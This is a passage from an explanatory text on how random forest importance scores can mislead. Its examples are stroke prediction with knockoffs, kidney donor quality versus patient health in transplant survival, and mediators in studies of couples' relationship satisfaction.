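The forest had 500 trees and tried about 16 variables at each split. Strokes are rare, so a forest that predicts one only when the estimated risk exceeds 50% will almost never predict any. The researchers therefore set the cutoff at about 3.3%. The forest then correctly identified 76.9% of the people who had a stroke (its sensitivity) and 71.4% of those who did not (its specificity). It caught about 95 of the 124 strokes but also raised roughly 1,255 false alarms, so about one warning in fourteen was correct.

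In the default ranking, forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out in one full breath) came first and forced expiratory volume (the amount blown out in a fixed time, usually the first second) came second. Their correlation was 0.94, the second highest in the data. Age came third, height fourth and a past operation to widen a heart artery fifth. All other scores were much smaller. If the ranking were a list of causes, height would matter more for strokes than blood pressure does.

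Wallace and colleagues point to a problem besides the correlation. The default importance score counts correct predictions at a cutoff of one half. Shuffling a variable can change that count only in the few places where a tree predicts a stroke, so the ranking depends on very few patients.

### Growing a second forest

To find out how well a forest could have predicted without a variable, analysts grow a second forest without that variable's information and compare the two on new cases.

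The simplest way to test a variable's importance is to remove it and compare the forest's predictions. Wallace and colleagues object that this also changes the size of the model. Forests sometimes predict better with a useless extra column, so the comparison reflects both the lost information and the smaller number of variables.

Shuffling the variable before growing the second forest keeps the number of variables the same. The second forest is trained to treat the shuffled column as noise, so it does not have to predict for combinations of values absent from its training data. But shuffling also removes the column's relations to the other variables, which changes how the trees choose among them.

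A knockoff, an artificial copy of a variable that keeps its relations to the other variables but carries no further information about the outcome, avoids both problems. According to *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters*, Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 for choosing variables rather than scoring them. An analyst gives a model both the real variables and their copies, then keeps the real variables that are clearly more important than their copies. Using the copies as negative controls limits the expected share of false discoveries. *Knockoff-ML* applies this procedure to health records, using Shapley importance to compare each variable with its copy.

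Wallace and colleagues used the copies as replacements instead:

1. Generate a knockoff of every variable, without using the outcome.
2. Set aside 20% of the people for testing, and grow a forest on the other 80% with the real variables.
3. Grow a second forest on the same 80%, with one variable replaced by its knockoff.
4. Predict strokes in the test group with both forests, giving the second forest the knockoff's values.
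5. Subtract the second forest's sensitivity and specificity from the first forest's. The differences are the variable's two scores.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other variable.

The three ways of growing a second forest often agree. Hooker and Mentch compared removing a variable, shuffling it and redrawing it from values that fit the other variables, which resembles using a knockoff. In their ten-variable simulation, all three methods gave the same ranking apart from chance variation, and ranked the correlated pair lower as its correlation rose. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature ranked high by the default score but low after its values were shuffled and the forest regrown, presumably because other variables carry much of the same information.

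As with a weight recorded in both kilograms and pounds, each of the two lung measures gets a low score when tested one at a time. The knockoff of forced expiratory volume keeps the real measurement's correlation of 0.94 with forced vital capacity. If that is its only link to the real measurement, the knockoff and the real measurement still have a correlation of 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.88. The second forest has this close substitute as well as the real vital capacity, so it predicts almost as well as the first. The same happens when vital capacity is replaced.

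Wallace and colleagues therefore also replaced whole groups of variables at once. They grouped variables by meaning as well as by correlation, first into seven broad groups, such as medication, then into 26 narrower ones, and finally into 78 single variables or small sets. The default score needs only one forest, but these 111 scores took an average of 52 minutes each and would have taken four days on a single processor. They used a university computing centre to run more than 100 at the same time.

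### The second ranking

The table shows how much worse the second forest did when knockoffs replaced each group or variable. The middle column gives the loss of sensitivity as a number of strokes.

| Replaced by knockoffs | Loss of sensitivity | Strokes out of 124 | Loss of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication (43 variables) | 0.056 | 7 | 0.004 |
| Measured risk factors (28) | 0.040 | 5 | 0.003 |
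| Diastolic blood pressure, one of those 28 | 0.032 | 4 | 0.013 |
| Self-reported medical history (27) | 0.024 | 3 | 0.013 |
| All sleep recordings (15) | 0.008 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Sleep continuity, part of the recordings | 0.024 | 3 | 0.006 |

Age and years of smoking also stood out for specificity, with losses of 0.013 and 0.012. The loss for age amounts to about 57 more false alarms among the 4,388 people who had no stroke. Neither lung measure stood out, and Wallace and colleagues do not name height among the leading variables.

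The differences are tiny. The largest sensitivity score amounts to seven strokes, and that is a net figure, since the second forest may have missed ten strokes that the first one caught and caught three that it missed. (The paper describes one test group of a fifth of the people, which would contain about 25 strokes, so a single stroke would change sensitivity by 0.04. The published scores fit whole numbers of strokes only if the researchers tested all 124, probably by setting aside each fifth in turn.)

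Two rows of the table also contradict others. Replacing all 15 sleep recordings made the model miss one more stroke, but replacing only those about sleep continuity made it miss three more. Replacing diastolic pressure alone lowered specificity more than replacing all 28 measured risk factors, which include it. Withholding more information should not harm predictions less, so these reversals probably come from chance in the trees and the knockoffs. Wallace and colleagues expected results to vary from run to run because there were few strokes, and they ran no significance tests. The order of the groups is therefore uncertain, and so is the contribution of the sleep recordings that prompted the study.

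The knockoffs are also imperfect copies. The researchers made them with a standard R function that assumes normal distributions, and they do not list this among the study's limitations. Many of the 157 variables are yes-or-no answers, such as whether someone takes a certain drug. The knockoff of such an answer is a number like 0.3 or −0.1, which gives the trees many more cutpoints to try. If the extra cutpoints lead to useless splits, the second forest predicts less accurately for a reason unrelated to lost information. This could inflate the scores of groups that are mostly yes-or-no answers, including medication.

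The theory behind knockoffs requires the analyst to know how the variables are distributed, and *Panning for Gold* (2016) includes preliminary simulations of what happens when that assumption is wrong. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a repair that converts each variable to a normal scale by its ranks, makes the knockoff on that scale and converts it back, so that the copy stays within the range of the real data. In their linear model of Boston house prices, the score of a zoning variable was about 220 with ordinary shuffling and 54 with repaired knockoffs. It was 0.72 with another of their methods, which shuffles only the part of a variable that the others cannot predict. The last two methods were both meant to avoid impossible cases, but their scores differed by a factor of 75.

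Even a perfect knockoff would not solve the problem of proxies. Blood-pressure medication ranks first for sensitivity but, like norepinephrine in intensive care, it may only mark people in whom a doctor has already found a risk. Wallace and colleagues did not examine whether the variables raised or lowered the risk, and they describe all their findings as associations, not causes.

### What lung function might stand for

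The default ranking puts lung function and height near the top, which Wallace and colleagues call novel but hard to explain physiologically. They find the second ranking more plausible but note that an intuitive result is not necessarily more correct. They are right to be cautious, because the default ranking of lung function is less odd than they suggest.

The review *Asthma and stroke* describes a study of 5,617 people. After adjustment for age and height, those with a lower forced expiratory volume had a higher rate of fatal stroke, by a factor of 1.38 in men and 1.62 in women. Smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes did not explain the link, which also held among people who had never smoked. In *Lung function and onset of cardiometabolic diseases*, an international study that followed people for about ten years, the risk of stroke fell by 19% for every 10% rise in forced vital capacity,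 measured as a percentage of its predicted value.

Part of the lung measures' high default score could still come from age, height and sex. Taller people have larger lungs, men have larger lungs than women, and lung function declines with age. If the two variables were unadjusted volumes, as their names suggest, low values would be more common in people who are older, shorter or female. Age was also in the model, but each split considered only about 16 of the 157 variables, so age was available at about one split in ten, and at least one of the two lung measures at about one in five. When age was unavailable, a lung measure could take its place.

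Height could be a proxy in the same way. It differs between men and women and, in many populations, between generations. A tree can split on sex at only one cutpoint but on height at dozens, so it can use height to separate the sexes roughly and then split again within each group.

Lung function would get a low knockoff score if it mattered only as a sign of age. It would also get one if it mattered in itself but smoking history, emphysema and the other variables already carried the same information. The knockoff scores therefore cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the two cohort studies favour the second for at least part of the effect. A useful test would be to replace each volume with a percentage of the value expected for the person's age, sex and height. If lung function still ranked high, body size and age could not be the main reason.

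### How medical papers report importance

To see how often researchers meet these problems, Wallace and colleagues reviewed 50 health papers published between March and August 2022 that cited Breiman's original article. Of these, 43 used a random forest, and 23 reported importance scores.

| Score reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Default permutation importance, alone or with other measures | 13 |
| Not stated | 8 |
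| How near the top of the trees a variable is used | 1 |
| Boruta | 1 |

The researchers count 22 of the 23 as flawed, all but the last. Eight papers do not name their score, so the researchers can only presume that these are flawed, though a reader cannot check or repeat a ranking without knowing which score it used. Only two of the 50 papers cited any work on the weaknesses of the default score and two more alluded to them, but two of those four still used that score.

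Boruta, the one method they accepted, was later found to have a similar weakness. It adds a shuffled copy of every variable to the data, grows forests repeatedly and keeps the variables that usually outscore the best copy. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 12 variables, four of them strongly correlated, with an outcome unrelated to any of them. Boruta wrongly selected each correlated variable in 34% to 37% of the data sets, compared with 5% to 11% for the others. It shuffles each column separately, so the copies lose the correlations that inflate the scores of the originals. Müller and colleagues shuffle whole rows instead, which preserves the correlations among the copies, and their method wrongly selected each of the 12 variables in 2% to 8% of the data sets.

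Some medical papers from 2026 are more careful. In *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, Lasong, Kala and colleagues (2026) state that they use impurity importance and warn that it does not establish the direction or cause of an effect. They compared a random forest with logistic regression on 387 women. The table shows five of the 12 variables. An odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of having used contraception, with the other variables held constant.

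| Variable | Possible values | Impurity importance | Rank | Odds ratio in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude score | 7 | 30.0 | 1 | 1.53 per point |
| Knowledge score | 6 | 24.7 | 2 | 1.05 per point (not significant) |
| Education above primary school | 2 | 9.4 | 3 | 2.72 |
| Age group | 3 | 9.0 | 4 | 0.97 (not significant) |
| At least one child | 2 | 4.6 | 10 | 2.95 |

Knowledge of contraception ranked second in the forest, but its p-value in the regression was 0.642. Lasong and colleagues suggest that knowledge may matter only in combination, for example when a woman also has a positive attitude, but they say they did not test this. The forest predicted better than the regression, with an AUC of 0.865 against 0.727, so it had probably found some pattern that the regression missed, though that pattern need not involve knowledge.

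A simpler explanation is that the two scores at the top are the only variables with more than three values, and impurity importance is biased towards variables with many cutpoints. Permutation importance on the out-of-bag cases would help to show how much of the knowledge score's rank came from this bias.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers coded the data. They split household wealth into two yes-or-no columns, which ranked seventh and eighth with scores of 7.2 and 6.4. Impurity scores can be added, and the sum of 13.6 would have put wealth third, ahead of education.

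Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer warning in *Treatment burden and health-related quality of life in adults with multiple conditions*. In their study of 765 people in Shandong, China, a quality-of-life index ranked first among the predictors of heavy treatment burden. They write that this does not make it the most important determinant, and that the forest does not independently confirm their regression, because they gave the forest only variables that the regression had kept. The index was also the only continuous variable, so the bias towards variables with many cutpoints may have helped it rank first, and a warning against causal reading does not correct for that bias.

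Zeleke, Belachew and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence, associated factors, and machine learning–based prediction of infertility among married women*, likewise state that importance reflects prediction rather than cause. Among 829 women in Ethiopia, education ranked near the top of the forest's importance scores but was not significant in the adjusted regression. Smoking, which had an odds ratio of 6.8, ranked lower, probably because only 33 women smoked. Yet they conclude that the agreement between forest and regression strengthens confidence in the factors identified. Both analyses used the same survey, so a confounder missing from it could bias both.

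## Donor quality and patient health in kidney transplant survival

American transplant rules give patients with a long life expectancy priority for the kidneys likely to last longest, so good kidneys tend to go to patients who already have good prospects. A random forest that predicts survival may then attribute to the kidney an effect that is due to the patient's health. Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, looked for this problem in the records of about 60,000 transplants. They removed the part of the kidney's quality score that they could predict from the other variables, then measured the importance of the rest.

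### A score for the kidney and a score for the patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees organ allocation in the United States, sums up the quality of a dead donor's kidneys in the Kidney Donor Profile Index, or KDPI. It runs from 0% for the best kidneys to 100% for the worst. At the time of the study, the calculation used ten facts about the donor: age, height, weight, ethnicity, high blood pressure, diabetes, cause of death, hepatitis C, whether surgeons took the kidneys after the heart had stopped, and creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. (In October 2024 OPTN dropped ethnicity and hepatitis C.)

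A formula turns facts about the donor into points. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2021) gives the example of a 52-year-old donor who died of a stroke. Age adds 0.175 points, high blood pressure 0.126, the stroke 0.088, donation after the heart stopped 0.133 and raised creatinine 0.112, while a height of 183 cm subtracts 0.060. The total is 0.574, so the risk of transplant failure is e^0.574, or 1.78, times that for a reference donor aged 40. The median donor in 2019 had a value of 1.29, so this donor's kidneys have 1.38 times the median risk. In the guide's table, that corresponds to a KDPI of about 80%, although its worked example gives 57%.

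For transplants between 2009 and 2019, the guide estimates that 80% of kidneys with a KDPI of 20% survive five years, compared with 69% of those with a KDPI of 80%. A patient's death counts as a failure of the kidney in these figures, so the patient's age and illnesses also affect them.

Each patient also has an expected post-transplant survival (EPTS) score, from 0% for the best expected survival to 100% for the worst. It uses age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier organ transplant. The review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* gives the formula. For someone without diabetes, 30 extra years of age add 1.41 points and an earlier transplant adds 0.40, so age has the largest effect.

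Patients with an EPTS of 20% or less get priority for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less. No similar rule matches the oldest patients with the worst kidneys, but doctors may still match them this way. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that a kidney with a KDPI of 96% may be the best option for a 75-year-old who has spent four years on dialysis and will soon be too ill for another operation.

### How allocation makes the kidney a proxy

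Suppose that kidney quality has no effect on patients' health, and that 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones are well five years after a transplant. There are 500 patients in each group, and 500 good and 500 poor kidneys. The younger patients get most of the good ones.

| Kidney | Younger patients | Older patients | Well after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 100 | 86% |
| Poor | 100 | 400 | 74% |

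The good kidneys look 12 points better only because of which patients received them. A forest trained on each patient's age could predict survival without using kidney quality, but, as with the lung measures, kidney quality can substitute for age at splits where age is unavailable.

Age is a confounder here. Kidney allocation gives better kidneys to healthier patients, which makes those kidneys look better than they are. Confounding by indication had the opposite effect in intensive care, where it made norepinephrine look harmful.

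### Keeping only the residual

The method of Wies and colleagues examines one variable at a time, in this case KDPI.

1. Grow a forest on all the variables and calculate the permutation importance of KDPI as usual.
2. Train a separate model to predict each patient's KDPI from the other variables, without using the outcome.
3. Subtract the predicted KDPI from the actual one. If the model expects 60% for a certain patient and the kidney had 75%, the residual is 15.
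4. Grow a second forest with the residual in place of KDPI and every other variable unchanged, and calculate the permutation importance of the residual.
5. Draw many random subsets, each with 63.2% of the patients, and repeat steps 2 to 4 in each. The scores show how much the residual's importance varies by chance.
6. Compare these scores with the ordinary score from step 1, and with zero.

The two tests are the comparisons in step 6. If the ordinary score lies above 95% of the subset scores, the researchers conclude that at least part of KDPI's importance comes from information it shares with other variables. If at least 95% of the subset scores lie above zero, the residual itself helps predict the outcome.

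The subsets contain no repeated patients, because a repeated patient could be in both a tree's training sample and its out-of-bag cases. Forests grown on fewer patients give systematically different scores, so the researchers shift the subset scores so that their average matches the residual's score in the full data.

If the model in step 2 follows its training data too closely, the residuals are too small and the variable looks less important than it is. If the model is too crude, the residuals still contain some information about the patient. Wies and colleagues suggest calculating each residual with a model that was not trained on that patient's data, but had not yet tried this. Conditional permutation, which shuffles a variable among similar cases, avoids the problem because it needs no such model.

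The method in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) also predicts the variable from the others, but then shuffles the residuals among the cases and adds them back to the predictions. The original model can make predictions from these rebuilt values, so the method doesn't need to train a second model on the outcome.

### The tests on simulated data

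In the first simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of six variables plus noise. The tested variable was the average of two of the others plus its own random component. The simulation used 1,000 data sets for each setting and a linear model in step 2. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result when the tested variable had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome.

| Correlation of the residual with the outcome | Shared information, 500 cases | Shared information, 5,000 cases | Residual helps, 500 cases | Residual helps, 5,000 cases |
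|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (variable has no effect) | 94.6% | 100% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 100% | 23.7% | 93.7% |
| 0.2 | 53.8% | 99.9% | 77.5% | 100% |

The top row shows a pure proxy. The tests almost always detect the shared information, and they wrongly find a contribution from the residual in only 2% of data sets, within the 5% that the method allows. Detecting a weak contribution takes thousands of cases. Because the method takes so much computation, all the simulations that the paper reports in full had only six variables, far fewer than most forests use.

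### The kidney's score before and after

The transplant records came from the United Network for Organ Sharing and covered adults who received a first transplant of a single kidney from a dead donor between January 2015 and early 2020. The researchers used a random survival forest to predict how long patients went before death, failure of the transplanted kidney or rejection, whichever came first. This kind of forest can also learn from patients who had none of these events before the records ended. The model's 29 variables were KDPI and 28 characteristics of the patient and the operation.

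EPTS ranked first, and KDPI ranked second with a score of 0.0087. By default, the software measures error as the share of patient pairs that the forest puts in the wrong order. If the researchers kept that setting, shuffling KDPI made the forest misorder about nine more pairs in every thousand.

Wies and colleagues then used a random forest to predict KDPI from the other 28 variables and replaced KDPI with the residual. The importance score fell substantially, though they show the new value only as a bar in a graph. The scores of EPTS, the patient's age and diabetes all rose. The residual still ranked second, and both tests were significant (p < 0.001). They conclude that part of KDPI's importance comes from patient characteristics, because of the allocation rules, but that donor quality is itself a major predictor.

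KDPI's second place depends partly on how the researchers grouped the information into variables. KDPI combines ten facts about the donor in one variable. The facts about the patient appear both in EPTS and separately, so when age is removed, the forest can still use the age information in EPTS. In *A novel machine learning approach generates personalized estimates*, a forest built to advise older transplant candidates ranked the patient's age and diabetes above the donor risk index for kidney survival. The donor index was not among the top five variables for patient survival.

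### When the residual removes too much

The fall in KDPI's score is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the outcome depends only on kidney quality, which has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1. The patient's age has no effect, but allocation gives it a correlation of 0.6 with quality. The formula that Gregorutti and colleagues derived for an ideal model, 2 × *a*² × Var(X), gives quality a score of 2 and age a score of 0.

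| Model | Kidney | Patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| With the kidney's full quality | 2.00 | 0 |
| With the residual only | 1.28 | 0.72 |

The patient's age predicts 36% of the variance in kidney quality. Taking the residual removes that part, so the second model recovers it from age. The kidney's score falls and the patient's rises, as in the transplant data, even though the entire effect comes from the kidney. The test therefore shows that two variables share information, but not which of them the shared effect comes from.

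A second simulation by Wies and colleagues shows the same weakness. The outcome was a yes-or-no event that depended on three variables. Two of them were related to each other and to a fourth variable, the proxy, which had no effect on the outcome. With 5,000 cases, the test for shared information was significant in 100% and 99.9% of data sets for the two related causes, and in 57% for the proxy. Only the other test reliably distinguished the causes from the proxy. It was significant in 100% of data sets for each cause and 6% for the proxy.

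The size of the fall in KDPI's score would be more informative than its statistical significance. In an ideal linear model, a variable's score falls by exactly the share of its variance that the other variables explain. If the patient's characteristics explained 15% of the variance in KDPI and its score fell by 60%, the original score was probably inflated because KDPI was standing in for those characteristics. A 15% fall would be no evidence of this. The comparison is only rough, because the exact relation breaks down when variables have combined effects, which are a common reason for using a forest.

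Other evidence suggests that much of the shared part is due to the kidney. According to OPTN, the association between KDPI and kidney survival changes very little after adjusting for patient characteristics, although OPTN notes in the 2024 edition of its guide that nobody has rechecked this since the formula changed. In Dahmen, Becker and colleagues (2019), *Validation of the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)*, a higher KDPI was associated with worse kidney function after one year and earlier loss of the kidney among 580 patients at a German hospital. Their transplants took place between 2007 and 2014, so the American matching rule cannot explain the result, though German doctors may have matched kidneys to patients in their own way.

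*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) proposes a score that avoids the loss of importance caused by correlation between variables. It estimates how much accuracy a model would lose without a variable if that variable were unrelated to the others. For kidneys, this means imagining that allocation ignored the patient's health. In the example with age, all the importance would then go to the kidney. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that this score stayed high for a correlated variable, while the ordinary score based on loss of accuracy shrank.

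This makes the estimate more uncertain, because it relies on the few young patients with poor kidneys and the few old patients with good ones. For perfectly correlated variables, such as a weight in both kilograms and pounds, *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that individual importance cannot be estimated.

### A patient trait that nobody recorded

The residual method can remove only what the recorded variables predict. Suppose the two groups in the example of 1,000 patients differ in frailty instead of age, and nobody records frailty. If no recorded variable predicts frailty, none predicts who gets a good kidney. The residual then equals the kidney's quality, and the false 12-point advantage remains. With enough patients, the test for shared information would not be significant and the test of the residual would be, just as if kidney quality had a real effect.

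Such traits probably matter in practice. OPTN expects clinicians to weigh a candidate's medical circumstances before accepting a high-KDPI kidney, and a surgeon's impression of how well the candidate would cope with a second operation is hard to record. The transplant hospital's performance also affects outcomes. If hospitals that have worse results for other reasons accept more high-KDPI kidneys, those kidneys will look worse than they are.

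A different design compares the two kidneys of one donor, transplanted into different people. In *Donor characteristics and their impact on kidney transplantation outcomes*, Schaapherder, Kaisar and colleagues (2022) counted the kidneys that failed within 90 days in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. If the donor matters, the share of pairs in which both kidneys fail should be higher than the square of the failure rate, which is the share expected if failures were independent.

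| Country | Pairs | Kidneys that failed | Pairs with two failures, by chance | Pairs with two failures, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,698 | 7.6% | 16 | 33 |
| United Kingdom | 11,744 | 6.2% | 45 | 88 |

Both kidneys from the same donor failed about twice as often as chance predicts in each country. Schaapherder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the donor has minimal influence once doctors have accepted a kidney. Their formula for the chance level gives a figure more than one and a half times the square of the failure rate, which makes the excess nearly disappear. Their counts suggest a moderate donor effect, although allocation may also make two patients who receive kidneys from the same donor resemble each other. More than four in five failures affected only one kidney of the pair, so much still depends on the patient, the operation or luck.

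### Accepting or refusing a kidney

Doctors refuse many donor kidneys because of their quality, despite a severe shortage, and Wies and colleagues wanted to know whether poor survival justifies this. They suggest that their results might support earlier work that questioned the refusals. But donor quality remained the second most important variable after they removed the shared part, which could equally be an argument for being selective.

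The importance score cannot show whether a patient should accept a particular kidney, because a patient who refuses one goes back to waiting, usually on dialysis, and may die before another offer comes. The forest was trained only on people who had received a transplant, so it had no information about what happens to those who refuse. Nor does a score of 0.0087 translate into years of life gained from a better kidney. Wies and colleagues state that their method identifies neither causal pathways nor the direction of effects. A study of the decision would follow patients from the day of an offer and compare those who accepted with similar patients who refused, and it would still have to account for unrecorded reasons for refusal.

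## Real influences that earn low scores in studies of couples

Most of the misleading rankings so far overstated a variable's importance. A ranking can also understate the importance of a real cause, particularly when the model includes a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. Late-evening coffee, for example, acts through hours of sleep. Studies of couples probably contain many mediators, because a person's health, temperament or money worries are likely to affect a relationship largely through how the partners treat each other.

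### What forests found in 43 studies

Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, pooled 43 data sets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples. Each study questioned both partners at least twice, and on average four times over 14 months. Together the studies included 2,413 measures, mostly questionnaire answers. The researchers used the answers from the start of each study to predict each person's satisfaction with the relationship at the start and end of the study, and the change in between.

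Individual variables, such as age or depression, described a person. Relationship variables, such as how often the couple fought, described the partner or the relationship. Both kinds could come from the person whose satisfaction the model predicted or from that person's partner. For each data set, the researchers grew a separate forest of 5,000 trees on each of seven combinations of these variables, then combined the results across the data sets.

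| Variables in the forest | Variance in satisfaction explained at the start |
|---|---|
| Partner's individual variables | 5% |
| Own individual variables | 19% |
| Both partners' individual variables | 21% |
| Partner's relationship variables | 15% |
| Own relationship variables | 45% |
| Both partners' relationship variables | 46% |
| Everything | 44% |

Satisfaction at the end of the studies was harder to predict, and relationship variables explained at most 18% of its variance. No combination of variables explained more than 5% of the change in satisfaction.

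The researchers ranked the variables with VSURF, a program that sorts variables by permutation importance and keeps a small top group that predicts about as well as a larger one. They grouped measures of the same topic across data sets and calculated how often VSURF kept a measure of each topic for at least one of the three predictions. The table shows the five highest rates of each kind.

| Relationship variable | Kept | Individual variable | Kept |
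|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's commitment, as the person sees it | 85% | Satisfaction with life | 88% |
| Appreciation | 72% | Depression | 74% |
| Sexual satisfaction | 71% | Negative mood | 73% |
| Partner's satisfaction, as the person sees it | 70% | Anxious attachment | 71% |
| Conflict | 69% | Avoidant attachment | 70% |

Having children (10%), gender (18%) and education (23%) had rates near the bottom. The rates are comparable only between variables of the same kind, so they do not show that satisfaction with life matters more than a partner's commitment.

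Individual variables added nothing to the predictions once the forest had a person's own view of the relationship. Joel and colleagues suggest that this is because relationship variables mediate the effects of individual ones. Depression, for example, might lower satisfaction by making people quarrel more and feel less appreciated. They conclude that depression and insecure attachment may matter little if people still build an appreciative relationship with little conflict. But depression may prevent many people from building such a relationship.

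### A cause with a score of zero

Suppose that each extra point of patience, A, raises a couple's skill at settling disagreements, M, by one point, and that each extra point of skill raises satisfaction, Y, by one point. Patience has variance 1. Skill also varies for reasons unrelated to patience, which adds another 1, so M has variance 2. In an ideal model, a variable's permutation importance is again 2 × *a*² × Var(X).

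If the model contains both patience (A) and M, the best prediction of satisfaction depends only on M, so patience has a coefficient and a score of 0, while M scores 2 × 1² × 2 = 4. Without M, the best prediction depends on A, which scores 2 × 1² × 1 = 2. With either model, one more point of patience raises satisfaction by one point.

The score of 0 correctly shows that asking about patience would not improve a prediction that already uses how well a couple settles disagreements, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to teach patience.

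In practice, M would come from a questionnaire. If the answers contain a random error of variance 1, the best prediction is half the answer plus half of A.

| Variables in the model | Score of A | Score of the other variable |
|---|---|---|
| A and M | 0 | 4 |
| A and a questionnaire about M | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A alone | 2 | – |

The more accurately researchers measure a mediator, the less important its cause appears. A random forest usually gives the cause some importance even when the mediator is perfectly recorded, because each split considers only a random subset of the variables, which sometimes leaves out the mediator.

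Joel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by growing separate forests for individual and relationship variables. Depression did well among the individual variables because that forest did not include conflict or appreciation. But the individual variables may also form a chain. If education affects satisfaction through income, stress and mood, a forest that contains all four will give education a low importance score. The program kept education 23% of the time, income 43%, stress 47% and depression 74%. Such a chain could produce this order, but other explanations would also fit.

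Joel and colleagues considered whether demographic variables did badly because the couples were too alike. They think this is unlikely, because more than half of the couples came from a project that deliberately recruited people with low incomes, and the results there were similar. This is good evidence against that explanation, but it does not address mediation.

### A simulation in which forests missed a cause

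In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) cites the work of Joel and colleagues as an example of using importance scores to learn about the world outside the model. Vowels, who had also used the scores this way, tested the practice on 10,000 simulated cases with known causes. In the simulation, the variable of interest, X, affects the outcome, Y, only through a mediator, D.

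| Variable | Place in the simulation | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | Causes D | 0.92 |
| D | Causes Y directly | −0.94 |
| K | Causes Y directly | −0.59 |
| A | Causes X and K | −0.60 |
| C | Causes X | 0.76 |
| F | Effect of X | 0.91 |
| G | Effect of D | −0.93 |
| H | Effect of Y | 1.00 |

When the forest had all eight variables, only H stood out, by both impurity and Shapley importance. X scored close to zero, although raising it by one unit raises Y by two.

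Vowels attributes this to regression in general rather than to forests, and the simulation's equations support that. Y equals 2K − D plus noise with a variance of 0.04, and 2H equals Y plus an error with the same variance. Since 2K − D and 2H are equally accurate estimates of Y, the best prediction is their average, K − 0.5D + H. An ideal model therefore gives X, A, C, F and G scores of exactly zero, although their correlations with Y range from 0.60 to 0.93 in absolute value.

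One error came from the forest itself, which ranked H first. In an ideal model, the permutation scores would be 7.3 for D, 3.5 for H and 1.3 for K. Vowels used scikit-learn's default settings, which let a regression forest consider every variable at every split. H almost determines Y by itself, so the trees gained little from splitting on anything else. Joel and colleagues made only a third of the variables available at each split, which should have weakened this effect.

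After Vowels removed H, the forest ranked C and D highest. Vowels calls this behaviour unpredictable, but the way trees grow suggests an explanation. K raises Y directly, but a high K usually comes with a high A, which lowers X and so lowers Y. Among cases with roughly similar values of D, these two links partly cancel. C has no such conflict, so it probably gives the trees better splits than K, even though K is a direct cause of Y. X became important in the linear regression and in a neural network only after Vowels also removed D.

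For exploratory research, Vowels recommends measuring the mutual information between each variable and the outcome, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This would find X, since it considers one variable at a time. It would also put H at the top, because no variable in the simulation is more informative about Y. Vowels also suggests causal discovery, which infers links between variables by testing whether they remain related when others are held constant. One such algorithm recovered most of the links in the simulation, but wrongly connected F to A instead of X and could not determine the direction of every link. Real questionnaire data would be harder, with more variables and unrecorded confounders.

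### A cause of satisfaction or another report of it

In H, a variable with no influence on the outcome can outrank the outcome's causes. Suppose that each point of patience directly raises satisfaction by one point, and that satisfaction makes people speak more warmly of their partners. If satisfaction and warm words each have additional variation with variance 1, patience scores 0.5 and warm words score 1.5. Patience and the questionnaire about M had the same scores, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the higher-scoring variable comes before or after satisfaction.

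Many of the variables that ranked high in the studies of couples could follow from satisfaction. Joel and colleagues illustrate appreciation with the statement "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life." Feeling lucky might make someone satisfied, or it might be a way of saying that they are satisfied. The researchers left trust, love, intimacy and passion out of the main analysis because these may be aspects of relationship quality itself. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also ran an analysis without eight more variables, including appreciation, conflict and sexual satisfaction. The remaining relationship variables explained less variance, but adding variables about the individuals and the partner's answers still raised the explained variance by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

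Three of the same researchers later examined how well people tell these topics apart. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) asked 2,000 Americans to rate 206 statements on 27 topics, such as trust and communication. In a second survey, 1,439 people each rated a random half of 408 statements on 34 topics. The researchers separated the variation the statements shared into a general factor, which affects all of them, and specific factors, which affect only some.

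The general factor, which corresponded to an overall good or bad feeling about the relationship, accounted for 73% of the shared variation in the first survey and 82% in the second. There were traces of separate factors for negative feelings, sex and emotional attachment, but they were too weak to measure on their own. The researchers chose eight statements to represent the general factor. One was "Our relationship makes my partner very happy", which Joel and colleagues had used as an example of the fourth-ranked relationship variable.

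Kim and colleagues think that people consult their overall feeling about the relationship when they answer specific questions. Someone who cannot remember how often their partner hugged them last week may assume it was often because they are happy. If they are right, researchers who use appreciation to predict satisfaction are partly using satisfaction to predict itself. The explanation is plausible but not established, because nearly all the statements were about relationships, which may have encouraged uniform answers, and each person took part only once. The general factor was distinct from a general habit of rating oneself favourably, and the correlation between the two was only 0.34.

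The results from 2020 are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. A report of today's feelings should predict today's satisfaction well, later satisfaction less well, and changes in satisfaction hardly at all. The forests' results fit this pattern, but a real cause that had already had its full effect before the study began would produce the same results. The partner's relationship variables explained 15% of the variance in a person's satisfaction at the start. That person's answering habits cannot explain this, so some of what the questionnaires measure must be common to both partners.

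### When a causal reading is defensible

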